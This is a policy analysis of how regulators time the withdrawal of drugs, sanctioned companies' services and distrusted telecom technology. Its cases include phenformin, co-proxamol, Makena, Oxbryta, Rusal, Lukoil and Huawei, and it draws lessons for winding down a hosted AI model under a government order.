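Phenformin was a tablet for adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. It let them control their blood sugar with a less strict diet and put off starting insulin. In some patients it also caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of them. In October 1976, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously recommended removing the drug. In April 1977, a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned for an emergency suspension.

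On 25 July 1977 the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, declared phenformin an "imminent hazard" and suspended its approval. No secretary had used this power before, which allows the government to stop a drug before holding a formal hearing. Yet Califano let general sales continue for up to 90 days, until 23 October. He also planned a voluntary scheme to supply the small number of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

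Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the order. Judge Corcoran (1977) set out the estimates behind it in *Forsham v. Califano*. Each year between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 users would develop lactic acidosis. This meant between 4 and 60 deaths a month nationwide, which implies that roughly 370,000 people were taking the drug. The normal procedure for removing it would have taken another six to 12 months, and Califano estimated in his order that between 10 and 700 people could die in that time.

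At the same monthly rates, 90 days of unchanged use would have caused between 12 and 180 deaths. The actual number was probably lower, because patients who switched early were no longer at risk. Califano's criteria for an imminent hazard help explain why he accepted the risk of these deaths. He considered how severe and likely the harm was, whether the drug would probably lose its approval eventually, and whether the public could be protected another way. He also considered the risk to current patients of removing the drug at once, given the other treatments available and the steps needed to adjust to them. Article 79 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent of this last criterion.

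Estimates of the deaths caused by phenformin ranged from four to 60 a month, and Califano did not know which end of the range was right. If the lowest estimate was correct, a rushed change of treatment for hundreds of thousands of diabetics might have done more harm than the drug, but if the highest was correct, each week of delay would have meant about 14 more deaths. A short, fixed wind-down period limited the deaths if the drug was that dangerous and still gave doctors some time to change treatments if it was not.

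The makers had proposed a less severe remedy, a labelling change they had made in January 1977 and expected to reduce the number of cases. Califano concluded that labelling would not cut use quickly enough "with so many lives at stake", and Corcoran found this reasonable.

The doctors and patients argued that a hazard could hardly be imminent if officials had had much of the data for a long time. They also argued that the 90-day delay and the limited supply scheme had no legal basis. Corcoran replied that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was likely during the months that formal proceedings would take, even if it was not a crisis. He reasoned that because the secretary "may" suspend a drug immediately under the law, he could also do it in stages. Corcoran called the aims of an orderly withdrawal and continued supply for a few patients "eminently reasonable".

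In the TikTok case, by contrast, Mulcahy took the regulator's six-month deadline as a sign that the risks were not especially urgent. Califano's delay was easier to defend because his order had already identified a danger in stopping too fast. Corcoran also applied a lenient test, asking only whether the decision was arbitrary, and he provisionally assumed that the estimate of deaths was correct. He refused to block the order but left the factual dispute unresolved. He had "the greatest concern" about the harm to patients who would lose the drug, but he thought the possible loss of life outweighed it.

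### Co-proxamol's three-year phase-out

Co-proxamol was a British painkiller that combined paracetamol with a weak opioid, dextropropoxyphene. Its withdrawal is unusually good evidence about a long wind-down, because researchers tracked prescriptions and deaths from seven years before the announcement until three years after the licences ended.

The main danger was overdose. The Committee on Safety of Medicines' *Withdrawal of co-proxamol products and interim updated prescribing information* (2005), a letter to doctors, put deaths at 300 to 400 a year in England and Wales, about a fifth of them accidental. A small multiple of the normal dose could kill, and alcohol made this more likely. The committee, which advised the UK's medicines regulator, found no robust evidence that co-proxamol relieved pain better than full-strength paracetamol alone. It could not identify any group of patients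 for whom the benefits might outweigh the risks.

The committee nevertheless told doctors to reassure patients that they did not have to stop immediately. From 31 January 2005 doctors were not to start new patients on the drug. Existing patients would change treatment at their next routine medication review, so surgeries did not have to see them all at once. Doctors were to stop giving the drug to people who were suicidal, prone to addiction or likely to drink while taking it. The letter also listed alternatives in the order doctors should try them, beginning with paracetamol and ibuprofen, so doctors knew the replacements on the day of the announcement.

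The committee initially wanted co-proxamol gone within six to 12 months, but the licences lasted until the end of 2007. According to the MHRA's *Co-proxamol withdrawal* (2007), a reminder from the regulator, the phased period was meant to let patients move to suitable alternatives. A small group were finding the change difficult or had a clinical need that other drugs did not seem to meet. After 2007, doctors could still take responsibility for prescribing these patients an unlicensed supply, which the maker of the leading brand agreed to keep producing. Long after the wind-down ended, a minister confirmed in a 2018 answer on Parallel Parliament that doctors could still prescribe co-proxamol to named patients.

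*Effect of withdrawal of co-proxamol on prescribing and deaths from drug poisoning* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2009) compared the three years of the phase-out in England and Wales with projections from earlier trends. Co-proxamol prescriptions were about 59% lower than projected and fell steeply in the first six months, so many doctors acted on the announcement long before the deadline.

The team first estimated that the phase-out had prevented 295 suicides. The Office for National Statistics then revised its data after finding problems in how it had coded deaths involving compound painkillers. Hawton (2011), *Erratum*, lowered the estimate, finding that suicides had fallen by 226 (48%), and that deaths including accidental poisonings had fallen by 268 (47%). Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2012), *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales*, later put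 the reduction between 2005 and 2010 at about 600 deaths.

Yearly counts in the follow-up study add up to 299 deaths from co-proxamol taken without other drugs during the three-year phase-out, when doctors could still prescribe it under licence. An immediate withdrawal would have prevented some of these deaths, and Ireland's experience gives a rough idea of how many.

Ireland withdrew the same drug, sold there as Distalgesic, in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* (Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues, 2010) found that sales to pharmacies fell from 40 million tablets in 2005 to 500,000 in 2006. Intentional overdoses treated in hospital fell more slowly, probably because people still had tablets at home.

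| Year of the withdrawal | Co-proxamol deaths in England and Wales | Change from the 1998–2004 average | Change in Irish hospital-treated overdoses from 2003–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2005, or 2006 in Ireland) | 157 | −42% | −72% |
| Second | 81 | −70% | −84% |
| Third | 61 | −78% | −94% |

If deaths in England and Wales had fallen as quickly as Irish overdoses, about 80 fewer people would have died in 2005 alone. This comparison is very approximate. The Irish study counted overdoses that reached hospital, and many people who die from this drug never get there. Deaths in England and Wales had also been falling before 2005, so some of the decline attributed to the phase-out in the table was part of an earlier trend. But the gap is widest in the first year, when British doctors were still moving their existing patients off the drug.

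The benefit of the extra time to patients is much harder to judge because neither team measured how well pain was controlled before or after the change. If most patients did equally well on paracetamol, the regulator could have kept to its original limit of 12 months or less with little harm to them. If many had months of poorly controlled pain while they tried one drug after another, the longer period is easier to justify.

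### Whether other painkillers took over the deaths

Doctors replaced much of the co-proxamol with other drugs. Between 2005 and 2010, prescriptions for co-codamol, which combines paracetamol with codeine, were 23% higher than expected from earlier trends, and those for tramadol were 19% higher. The withdrawal would have achieved little if patients had taken overdoses of those drugs instead.

Hawton and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in deaths from seven other painkillers. They estimated four more suicides per quarter from those drugs (95% confidence interval from eight fewer to 16 more), compared with 21 fewer from co-proxamol. Complete replacement is therefore unlikely, but a fair amount of partial replacement is possible. Some replacement clearly occurred in Ireland, where overdoses involving other prescription compound painkillers rose by 44%, although this increase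 was only about a fifth the size of the fall in Distalgesic overdoses.

Total suicides in England and Wales did not fall. The researchers suggest the recession that began in 2008 may have hidden the benefit. They could not test whether people had switched to methods other than poisoning, but thought a large shift unlikely because people often prefer a particular method.

The whole country changed policy at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They extended the 1998–2004 trend in a straight line and treated the difference between that line and what actually happened as the effect of the withdrawal. Six years is a long time to extend a trend, and other things changed in those years, such as a sharp drop in prescriptions for anti-inflammatory painkillers after an unrelated safety scare. Two of the researchers had also given evidence about co-proxamol to the regulator.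 But they left out deaths involving several drugs, in which co-proxamol was often the lethal one, so they may have underestimated the benefit. Deaths in Scotland also fell by about half in the first two years.

The MHRA's *(Dextro)propoxyphene* credits the withdrawal with saving 300 to 400 lives a year, whereas the six-year study suggests about 100. The higher figure matches the number of people who used to die from the drug each year. It seems to be based on the assumption that all those deaths would have continued without the withdrawal and that none were replaced by deaths from other drugs.

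### Why Makena got no time

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In 2011 the FDA gave it accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition to be sold on early evidence while its maker runs a confirmatory trial. That trial, of 1,708 women in nine countries, found almost no difference in early births and no benefit to the babies. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, reports that 11.0% of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on a placebo.

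The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020. The maker contested this, and in October 2022 outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for removal. Covis Pharma, which by then owned the drug, offered in March 2023 to withdraw it voluntarily after a 21-week wind-down, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. This was the length of a full course, so women already in treatment could have finished. Covis could also have sold its remaining stock.

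The FDA refused, and on 6 April 2023 it withdrew approval of Makena and its generic versions, effective that day. According to BioPharma Dive, the decision found "no justification for keeping the product on the market", even for patients with no other treatment. The agency's question-and-answer page, *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*, says that when a drug has not proved effective, "no level of risk is justified".

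Covis argued that the evidence was mixed and that the drug had a good safety record. A pooled analysis had found that the same hormone reduced early births among high-risk women, but it did not persuade the FDA's staff. Doctors also disliked having no other treatment to offer. According to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023), the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had backed Makena in 2020 as the only option available.

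The FDA had the better argument on timing. A wind-down normally lets people keep using a useful product while they look for another, but Makena did not appear to be useful and there was no other approved drug to switch to. Twenty-one more weeks would have exposed women to side effects for no demonstrated benefit. A delay would have been easier to justify if stopping halfway through a course were dangerous, but Covis reportedly wanted one so that women could finish treatment and it could use up its stock.

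This second reason made the request look self-interested. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar quoted by Craven, thought the proposal was "likely just an extension of sales". The FDA could have separated the two interests by barring new patients and allowing supply only to women already on the drug. The wind-down would then have ended by itself within 21 weeks. But if Covis had withdrawn the drug voluntarily, the FDA would still have had to deal with other companies' generic versions, and the drug centre told the Pink Sheet (*Makena*) that a formal order offered "greater certainty".

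The FDA rejected a wind-down in its order but tolerated a small one in practice. It acknowledged that clinics and pharmacies still held some of the drug and that some doctors might go on using it, so some patients probably had time to finish treatment. American Regent, which made a generic version, told customers in its *Product Information Bulletin* (2023) that it had stopped distribution immediately but that stock might remain in doctors' offices and pharmacies.

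By the time of the refusal, the drug had stayed on sale for two and a half years after the FDA's own staff proposed removing it. The hearing to which the maker was entitled took up most of that time. Women were still starting treatment in March 2023, long after the confirmatory trial had failed. Barring new patients during those years would have been far more useful than allowing a few extra weeks at the end.

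British regulators had reasoned differently about co-proxamol, a much more dangerous drug that also had no proven advantage. Its users would still need pain treatment the day after it was withdrawn, and a doctor had to work out which treatment to use. The wind-down gave doctors time to do this, and they would have needed that time even if co-proxamol had not relieved pain.

### Oxbryta's sudden disappearance

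On 25 September 2024 Pfizer announced the worldwide withdrawal of Oxbryta, its daily tablet for sickle cell disease. People with the disease inherit an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Their red blood cells become stiff and curved and can block blood vessels, causing severe pain, strokes and organ damage. Oxbryta raised haemoglobin levels and slowed the destruction of red cells.

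Pfizer withdrew Oxbryta without a halt order, but patients lost their supply as suddenly as if regulators had issued one. The FDA's *Oxbryta (voxelotor) by Pfizer*, an alert to patients and doctors, states that the company was ending distribution, all clinical trials and its expanded access programmes, which supply drugs to patients outside the normal market. Patients who were doing well on the drug therefore had no official way to keep getting it.

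The company cited deaths in its own trials. The SCDAA's *MARAC Statement* (2024), from the medical advisers of a US patients' association, reports that in a study of children at higher risk of stroke, eight died in the group taking Oxbryta and two in the comparison group. *Drug development for sickle cell disease* reports eight deaths among 88 patients in another trial. These numbers are small, and people with severe sickle cell disease often have other serious conditions. But each week of a wind-down would have prolonged the possible risk to the patients it was meant to protect.

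The National Alliance of Sickle Cell Centers urged patients not to stop taking the drug abruptly and to agree a plan for reducing the dose, according to MDedge's *Pfizer’s Withdrawal of SCD Drug Raises Questions*. Pfizer had ended the supply in one day, so patients who followed this advice presumably relied on tablets they already had. Those with few left had less chance to stop safely.

There is little evidence about what happened to patients after Pfizer withdrew Oxbryta. One clinic in Chicago had 32 adults taking the drug at the time. Staff reached all of them within five days, and all but three reduced their dose over two weeks. Their average haemoglobin fell from 8.2 to 7.7 grams per decilitre. In the following six months, the group had 10 emergency visits and needed 13 units of blood, compared with seven visits and nine units in the six months before. They had 15 hospital admissions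 in each period. Apart from the fall in haemoglobin, these changes could easily have been due to chance.

These patients had quick notice and mostly stopped gradually, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when someone runs out without warning. ReachMD's *Voxelotor Withdrawal and Its Impact on Sickle Cell Crisis* (2025) describes another small study that found a surge in severe complications after the withdrawal. Neither result shows how the patients would have fared had they stayed on Oxbryta, which may itself have been causing complications. To find out, researchers would have had to keep some patients on a drug that Pfizer suspected of causing deaths.

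Oxbryta might still return to the market. According to CheckRare, a new analysis of trial data has gone to the FDA for that purpose. The drug's benefits are also uncertain. *Rethinking Sickle Cell Disease as a Systemic Vasculopathy* notes that it has not conclusively reduced pain crises or organ damage. Like Fable 5's customers in June 2026, patients and doctors do not know whether the product will return, but they cannot postpone treatment until they find out.

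Crizanlizumab, another sickle cell drug, is no longer on the market, but some patients in several regions can still get it through compassionate use, an exemption for people with few other options. A large trial found that it prevented no more pain crises than a placebo but raised no new safety concerns. Makena had been given no official delay because of doubts about whether it worked. Individual exceptions were still possible for crizanlizumab despite similar doubts, probably because the main risk to a patient who continued was that the treatment would not help.

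### An 18-month deferral for hydroxyethyl starch

Hospitals use hydroxyethyl starch infusions to replace fluid in the bloodstream after sudden blood loss. In 2013 European regulators restricted the product because it increased the risk of kidney injury and death in certain patients, including those with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. The restrictions did not work well enough, and in 2018 regulators added more. These included staff training, controlled access for hospitals and packaging warnings, according to FDAnews' *EU Gives Update on Hydroxyethyl-Starch Solution Suspensions* (2022).

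A study that the makers had to carry out found that hospitals were still giving the infusions to patients who should not have them. On 24 May 2022, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2022) required member states to suspend the product. In exceptional cases, a country could delay this for up to 18 months if it considered that necessary for public health. The 18 months ran from the date of the decision, so every delay had to end by late November 2023, no matter when hospitals began to prepare.

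The decision attached several conditions. The maker had to keep the 2018 safeguards in place and immediately stop supplying any hospital it learned was ignoring them. The country had to be able to enforce and monitor those safeguards, tell the European Medicines Agency within a month that it was using the deferral, and suspend the product without delay if the conditions were no longer met.

This design allows for differences between countries in how they treat blood loss and how quickly they can change. A health authority makes the decision, and it has less reason than a maker to exaggerate the need for more time. An authority responsible for a whole country can still be wrong about individual hospitals, but the decision lets the maker cut off one hospital without affecting the rest.

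The deferral was weak because it relied on safeguards that had already failed. The Commission ordered the suspension because hospitals had not followed the 2018 measures, then allowed up to 18 more months on condition that they follow them. The threat of losing supply gave hospitals a new reason to comply. But the maker had to act only "if information becomes available" about a breach, and each time it acted it would lose a customer. The deferral's safety therefore depended on each country's own inspections. The Commission required countries to monitor the safeguards but did not ask them to report how many patients suffered kidney injury or died during the deferral.

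### Applying these cases to hosted software

An order that ends distribution at once is much harsher on users of a hosted AI model than on users of a drug, because a hospital has no stock of the model to use up. Patients coming off Oxbryta could taper their dose with their remaining tablets, but a hospital could phase out a hosted model only if the order let the provider keep it running.

An end date is more reliable for a hosted AI model than for a drug, because nobody can keep using the model once the provider and its resellers all comply. Irish pharmacies bought no Distalgesic in 2008, yet the drug still appeared in 26 recorded overdoses that year. Published weights, however, would remain available after a withdrawal, like the tablets left in people's homes.

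The rule against new co-proxamol patients would be fairly easy to copy, but closing a model to new customers could still let existing ones expand their use. A doctor knows whether a patient is new to a drug, but if a hospital with an account connected another department to the model, the provider might see only a rise in requests. An authority could deal with this by capping each customer's use at its level before the order. It could also check compliance daily from the provider's records, while Hawton's team had to work with quarterly prescription figures.

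Exemptions are harder to copy for AI systems. A doctor who prescribed co-proxamol after 2007 knew the patient, could see which alternatives had failed and took responsibility for the decision. Software has no obvious equivalent to that doctor. A customer that asks to keep a model is assessing its own needs, and the provider that might check the claim earns money from that customer. The triage hospital is one of the easier cases, because its clinicians could certify that they did not have enough nurses to sort patients by hand. But if two hundred companies each claimed that their recruitment software was essential, an authority would have little other evidence to judge by.

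With an AI system, the people at risk may also differ from those who benefit. Patients taking phenformin got the benefit as well as the danger, and could discuss both with a doctor. If attackers can misuse an AI model, much of the risk falls on people who don't use it, as in the data protection cases, and neither a hospital nor its patients can accept that risk for them.

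## Wind-down licences in sanctions

Drug regulators worked out each withdrawal separately, but the US Treasury has a standard procedure for sanctions. It bans dealings with a company immediately, and often publishes a general licence the same day that lets anyone finish existing business by a fixed date. The licence gives customers time to leave lawfully, but it does not require suppliers to keep serving them. In 2025 Microsoft cut off service to an Indian oil refiner within ten days of new EU sanctions, then restored it after the refiner sued.

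### What the standard licence permits

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US sanctions. When it blocks a company, Americans must stop dealing with the company and freeze any of its property they hold. The same rules apply to any business the company owns at least half of. A factory waiting for metal from a blocked supplier could not legally pay for it without permission.

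A general licence gives everyone that permission without an application. OFAC (2021) reproduces a typical example, General License 12, which covered 12 companies tied to Russian businessmen. It allowed transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary to the maintenance or wind down" of operations and contracts in effect before 6 April 2018, the day OFAC issued it. The licence expired at 12:01 a.m. on 5 June, and Americans who had used it then had 10 business days to send OFAC a detailed report of every transaction. Those reports would have shown who depended on the companies, but too late to help officials choose the expiry date.

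Winding down a relationship means taking the steps needed to end it, while maintenance lets it continue for the time being. According to the law firm Orrick (2018), OFAC explained in September 2018 that maintenance generally meant performing contracts from before the ban at a level "consistent with past practices".

Deciding how much new business to allow during a wind-down is difficult. In an example that the trade journal WorldECR took from OFAC's guidance, a customer could place a new purchase order after the ban if a contract from before the ban required it. A licence that covers only winding down is stricter. When OFAC gave companies time to end their dealings with the Belarusian Potash Company in December 2021, it warned that they could not sign new purchase contracts or stockpile goods unless the wind-down required it. Without this rule, buyers could have bought years of supply during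 the wind-down and sent the company more money than if there had been no sanctions.

For a hosted AI model, permission for maintenance would mean capping each customer's use at its level before the order. A hospital with permission only to wind down could arguably use the model just for as long as it needed to install and test a replacement.

### How Rusal's deadline kept moving

Rusal, the largest aluminium producer outside China, was one of the 12 companies covered by General License 12. OFAC blocked it because the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska controlled it, not because of any problem with its metal. Its customers initially had 60 days to wind down their dealings with it.

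The first licence was seriously flawed because it let customers keep buying from Rusal but made them pay into a frozen account in the United States, so the company could not use the money to make more aluminium. Exports of goods from the United States to Rusal were also forbidden. Aluminium prices jumped, and the law firm Steptoe (2018) wrote that the sanctions had "roiled the global aluminum market" and raised fears of a worldwide supply shock.

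OFAC replaced the licence after 17 days. General License 14 gave Rusal's customers until 23 October, let them pay the company normally and allowed it to use its frozen funds for maintenance. Aluminium prices fell back on the news. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the government was "not targeting the hardworking people who depend on RUSAL" (quoted in CM Trade Law, 2018). He cited the impact on US partners and allies, and said the extra time would let the Treasury consider Rusal's request to be removed from the list.

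The Treasury then extended the deadline five more times. The dates below come from OFAC's *Publication of Ukraine-Related Web General License 14 and Subsequent Iterations* (2021).

| Licence | Date issued | New deadline | Time added | Notice before the old deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 April 2018 | 5 June 2018 | 60 days from the ban | None |
| 14 | 23 April 2018 | 23 October 2018 | 140 days | 43 days |
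| 14A | 21 September 2018 | 12 November 2018 | 20 days | 32 days |
| 14B | 12 October 2018 | 12 December 2018 | 30 days | 31 days |
| 14C | 9 November 2018 | 7 January 2019 | 26 days | 33 days |
| 14D | 7 December 2018 | 21 January 2019 | 14 days | 31 days |
| 14E | 16 January 2019 | 28 January 2019 | 7 days | 5 days |

OFAC removed Rusal from its sanctions list on 27 January 2019, the day before the last licence expired. By then, extensions had lengthened the original 60-day wind-down period to almost ten months.

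### Bargaining over ownership

The extensions let the Treasury put pressure on Rusal's owners. On the day it issued General License 14, OFAC (2018) said that Rusal could get relief through "divestment and relinquishment of control" by Deripaska. In October, a Treasury spokesperson said the Treasury had granted a further extension because officials were still reviewing proposals from Rusal and its parent company, En+, for changes in governance and control, according to WorldECR (2018).

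The companies eventually reduced Deripaska's stake, ended his control and accepted boards with a majority of independent directors, as International Trade Insights (2019) reports. They also agreed to continuing audits and reports. Deripaska himself stayed on the sanctions list. Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019) describes the licence as giving the companies "time to reorganize", a different purpose from giving their customers time to leave.

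The licence worked as a means of changing who controlled Rusal, but it served customers less well. After October, no extension added more than 30 days, which is very little time to arrange another supply of aluminium. The lengths make more sense as time for the next round of talks. In December, a manufacturer could see that its permission would end on 21 January, and it learned only five days before that date that it had another week. If it had already paid for a new supplier, the expense would have proved unnecessary.

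Customers' payments kept Rusal in business, so the threat to end them was much of the Treasury's leverage. If the Treasury had allowed customers a fixed year of payments and set Rusal separate deadlines for its reorganisation, Deripaska would have had less reason to give up control. An authority that uses a wind-down period to bargain with a supplier therefore passes some of the uncertainty on to the supplier's customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also bargained with Anthropic over the conditions for restoring Fable 5, but customers had no access to the model during the talks.

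### Two fixed periods for Iran

The Treasury set fixed deadlines when President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Companies had 90 days, until 6 August, to end business in areas such as cars and precious metals, and 180 days, until 4 November, for oil, shipping and some banking. OFAC's guidance on bartering for Iranian oil therefore applies from 5 November.

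Both dates were public from the first day, so a company could plan its departure without following any negotiations. Setting deadlines by sector also spared officials from judging thousands of individual requests. But a company's sector is only a rough guide to how long it needs. A carmaker with a partner factory in Iran could easily need longer than an oil trader with one cargo left to deliver, yet it had half the time. An equivalent rule for an AI system would give hospitals 180 days and recruiters 90, whether or not a particular hospital already had a replacement.

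The Treasury has allowed much shorter periods when fewer people were involved. In June 2020 it blocked two companies and their ships for allegedly helping Venezuela evade oil sanctions, and gave their customers just over a month to wind down their dealings, according to Mondaq.

### Lukoil's 30 days and 18 months

On 22 October 2025 OFAC blocked Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, to reduce funding for the war in Ukraine. It issued separate licences for different groups that dealt with them. Most businesses got 30 days to wind down, with no permission for maintenance (OFAC, 2026). Lukoil's petrol stations outside Russia could keep operating and selling fuel to drivers, at first for the same 30 days. A pipeline and an oil project in Kazakhstan that involve the companies got permission with no end date.

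OFAC let the broad licence lapse on 21 November, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, and kept only narrower ones for parts of Lukoil. These narrower licences have lasted much longer. Lester (2026), in *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027*, reports the latest extension of two of them, which brings their total duration to about 18 months.

The long period is easier to defend because of a condition on payments. In guidance from April, OFAC (2026) allows Lukoil's foreign businesses to buy fuel, pay staff and use information technology services, but bars anyone from sending funds to a person or account in Russia. Drivers in other countries can therefore still fill their cars without the money going directly to Russia. A safeguard on an AI model could similarly block harmful uses while allowing others, but it is much harder to be sure that it works, because a model's provider has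 to infer what a user intends, whereas a bank can see where a payment is going.

OFAC also used its Rusal tactics with Lukoil. A separate licence allows Lukoil to negotiate the sale of its foreign business, but OFAC must approve any deal and can revoke the licence if Lukoil does not seem to be negotiating in good faith. A buyer would have to cut all ties with Lukoil and leave the purchase money frozen until the sanctions end. OFAC did not approve a sale to the US investment firm Carlyle, according to Kommersant's *Минфин США не разрешил продажу зарубежных активов ЛУКОЙЛа инвесткомпании Carlyle* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Kommersant reported that the permission to negotiate, which was due to end two days later, would run until 19 December.

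### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A company can lose a service before anyone establishes that the supplier has to stop providing it. Nayara Energy runs a large refinery at Vadinar in western India and owns about 8% of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13% of Nayara. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, three months before the US action against Rosneft.

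Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost access to email and Teams. Nayara said it could not reach its own data either, and it blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU rules (WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025)). It was unclear how the European sanctions applied, because the supplier was American and the customer Indian.

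Nayara asked the High Court in Delhi to order Microsoft to resume service, arguing that the suspension breached their contract. The court notified Microsoft of the case on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored everything at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). The judges recorded that the immediate complaint was resolved, told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred.

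Nayara described this as a decision in its favour, but the court did not rule on whether EU law had required the suspension. Microsoft said it was still in discussions with the European Union, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Microsoft resumed service while those discussions continued, which suggests it had not been certain it had to stop. It could presumably have held the discussions first and kept Nayara's email running.

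The harm Microsoft did is hard to separate from the other effects of the sanctions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara had to cut back refining, but attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The shipowners' response shows that other suppliers also wanted to withdraw quickly.

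### Why suppliers leave early, and what might stop them

A supplier that stops too soon usually loses one customer's payments, but if it stops too late, it risks large fines or being sanctioned itself. Most of the harm from an early stop falls on the customer and on people, such as drivers or patients, who have no contract with the supplier. Leaving immediately can therefore be sensible for the supplier even if the law probably allows it to stay. Anthropic faced a similar calculation in June 2026 when it cut off American users whom the order did not cover, although it also had no quick way to identify them.

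A published licence reduces the fear by making clear what is lawful. OFAC extends this assurance to foreign companies, which it can punish for dealing with a blocked company even if they do no business in the United States. In 2018 it announced that it would not sanction them for anything that General License 14 allowed Americans to do. Its Lukoil guidance contains a similar assurance and lists information technology services among the permitted activities. If the EU had published an equally specific permission for Nayara's software suppliers on 18 July, Microsoft would have had much less reason to suspend service before asking whether it had to.

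Wind-down rules also need to protect companies that make honest mistakes. For some humanitarian licences, OFAC (2022) lets banks rely on the information they ordinarily have, unless they know or have reason to know that a payment falls outside the licence. A similar rule for an AI wind-down would protect a cloud company that kept serving a hospital whose claim to qualify was plausible but wrong. Without such a rule, the company might have to investigate every customer or drop them all.

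These protections have limits. In a later round of sanctions on Iranian banks, the Treasury promised not to punish foreign companies that left by a set date, but according to JD Supra, the promise did not cover dealings that could already be sanctioned. A supplier unsure about its earlier conduct might therefore still prefer to leave quietly. A licence also allows a supplier to stay but does not require it to, and some will leave to protect their reputation or because the paperwork is too expensive for one customer.

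Contracts can put some pressure on suppliers to keep serving customers, as Nayara's lawsuit did, but most customers cannot get a court to act within days. An authority could instead require suppliers to give notice before leaving early and to let customers retrieve their data. Forcing a supplier to keep running a system it believes is dangerous would be harder to justify, because the supplier may know more about the danger than the authority does. A notice rule could exempt such a supplier and still cover one that left only because it feared a penalty.

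## Bans on Huawei and Kaspersky technology already in use

A wind-down licence lets customers temporarily keep using what they have, but networks and software also need maintenance, often from the supplier the authority distrusts. The US Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order in 2026, had already faced this problem twice. It allowed maintenance of Huawei's telecommunications equipment for almost 15 months after restricting the company in 2019. In 2024 it let Kaspersky keep updating its antivirus software for about 100 days after deciding to ban the software.

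### What the Huawei licence allowed

On 16 May 2019 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, put the Chinese company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. Anyone sending them American goods, software or technology then needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. American phone companies could still use Huawei's equipment and import more of it, but repairing a network can involve sending the manufacturer software or technical details of a fault, which now required a licence.

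Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored some of this trade for 90 days. Its *Temporary General License* (2019) let companies carry out contracts signed by 16 May to maintain networks that were already fully operational, including with software updates and patches. Companies could also support Huawei phone models that were on sale by that date, tell Huawei about security flaws in its products, and work with it on technical standards for 5G mobile networks. Before each export, the exporter had to write down how it met the license's terms and keep the record.

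BIS moved the end date five times: in August 2019 to 18 November, in November to 16 February 2020, in February to 1 April, in March to 15 May, and in May to 13 August. The August 2019 extension also added tablets, smart watches and home internet equipment to the devices that companies could support, and dropped the provision on 5G standards as unnecessary. It required Huawei, instead of the exporter, to certify what it would use each item for. Huawei was best placed to know this, but the change meant that BIS relied on certifications from a company it had just listed as a security risk.

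Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the November extension would help carriers serve "some of the most remote areas of the United States" (quoted in Tzinova, 2019, *Commerce Department Extends the Temporary General License for Huawei*). Commerce announced that extension, and the one in May 2020, on the day the licence was due to expire, so rural carriers faced the same uncertainty as Rusal's customers.

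### Why BIS allowed repairs but not growth

Every new Huawei mast would have added to the equipment that carriers eventually had to replace. Some companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to extend the licence to equipment newer than May 2019. BIS refused, explaining in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) that the licence was meant to give companies time to find other suppliers. From August 2019, BIS allowed bug fixes and security patches only if they did not "enhance the functional capacities" of the original product.

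Patches are easier to justify because an unpatched network endangers people other than its owner. BIS asked for public comments in March 2020 and received 25. One commenter argued that phones without updates could create security gaps in the wider wireless system. Twelve comments, from individuals or anonymous writers, were highly critical of Huawei or the licence, and BIS summarised them as calling for the licence's immediate removal. BIS agreed with them about Huawei but thought the licence was narrow enough to be safe.

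By August 2020 BIS had also accepted that repeated short extensions burdened companies and the government. It let the licence expire but made one part permanent. That part covers only security research critical to keeping existing networks reliable (Commerce Department, 2020). People can still tell Huawei about a flaw, but if Huawei needs American software or parts to fix it, the supplier has to apply for an individual licence.

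### What rural carriers still had to replace

Equipment already installed stayed in place when the licence ended. An association of rural carriers had told BIS that up to a quarter of them used Huawei's products, and carriers wanted to replace older systems only on their normal schedule.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the removal programme, which pays smaller carriers to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. By law, each carrier must finish within a year of receiving its first payment. In 2022, according to the FCC, the programme had only enough money to pay carriers 39.5% of what they had been promised. Congress did not cover the $3 billion shortfall until late 2024 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*).

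The FCC then reminded one large group of carriers that they had to finish by 8 May 2026. In February their trade association said this was impossible because of delays in permits, supplies and labour, and warned that rural customers might lose service (Broadband Breakfast (2026)). The FCC gave 26 companies more time in May and four more in June. By the middle of June carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026).

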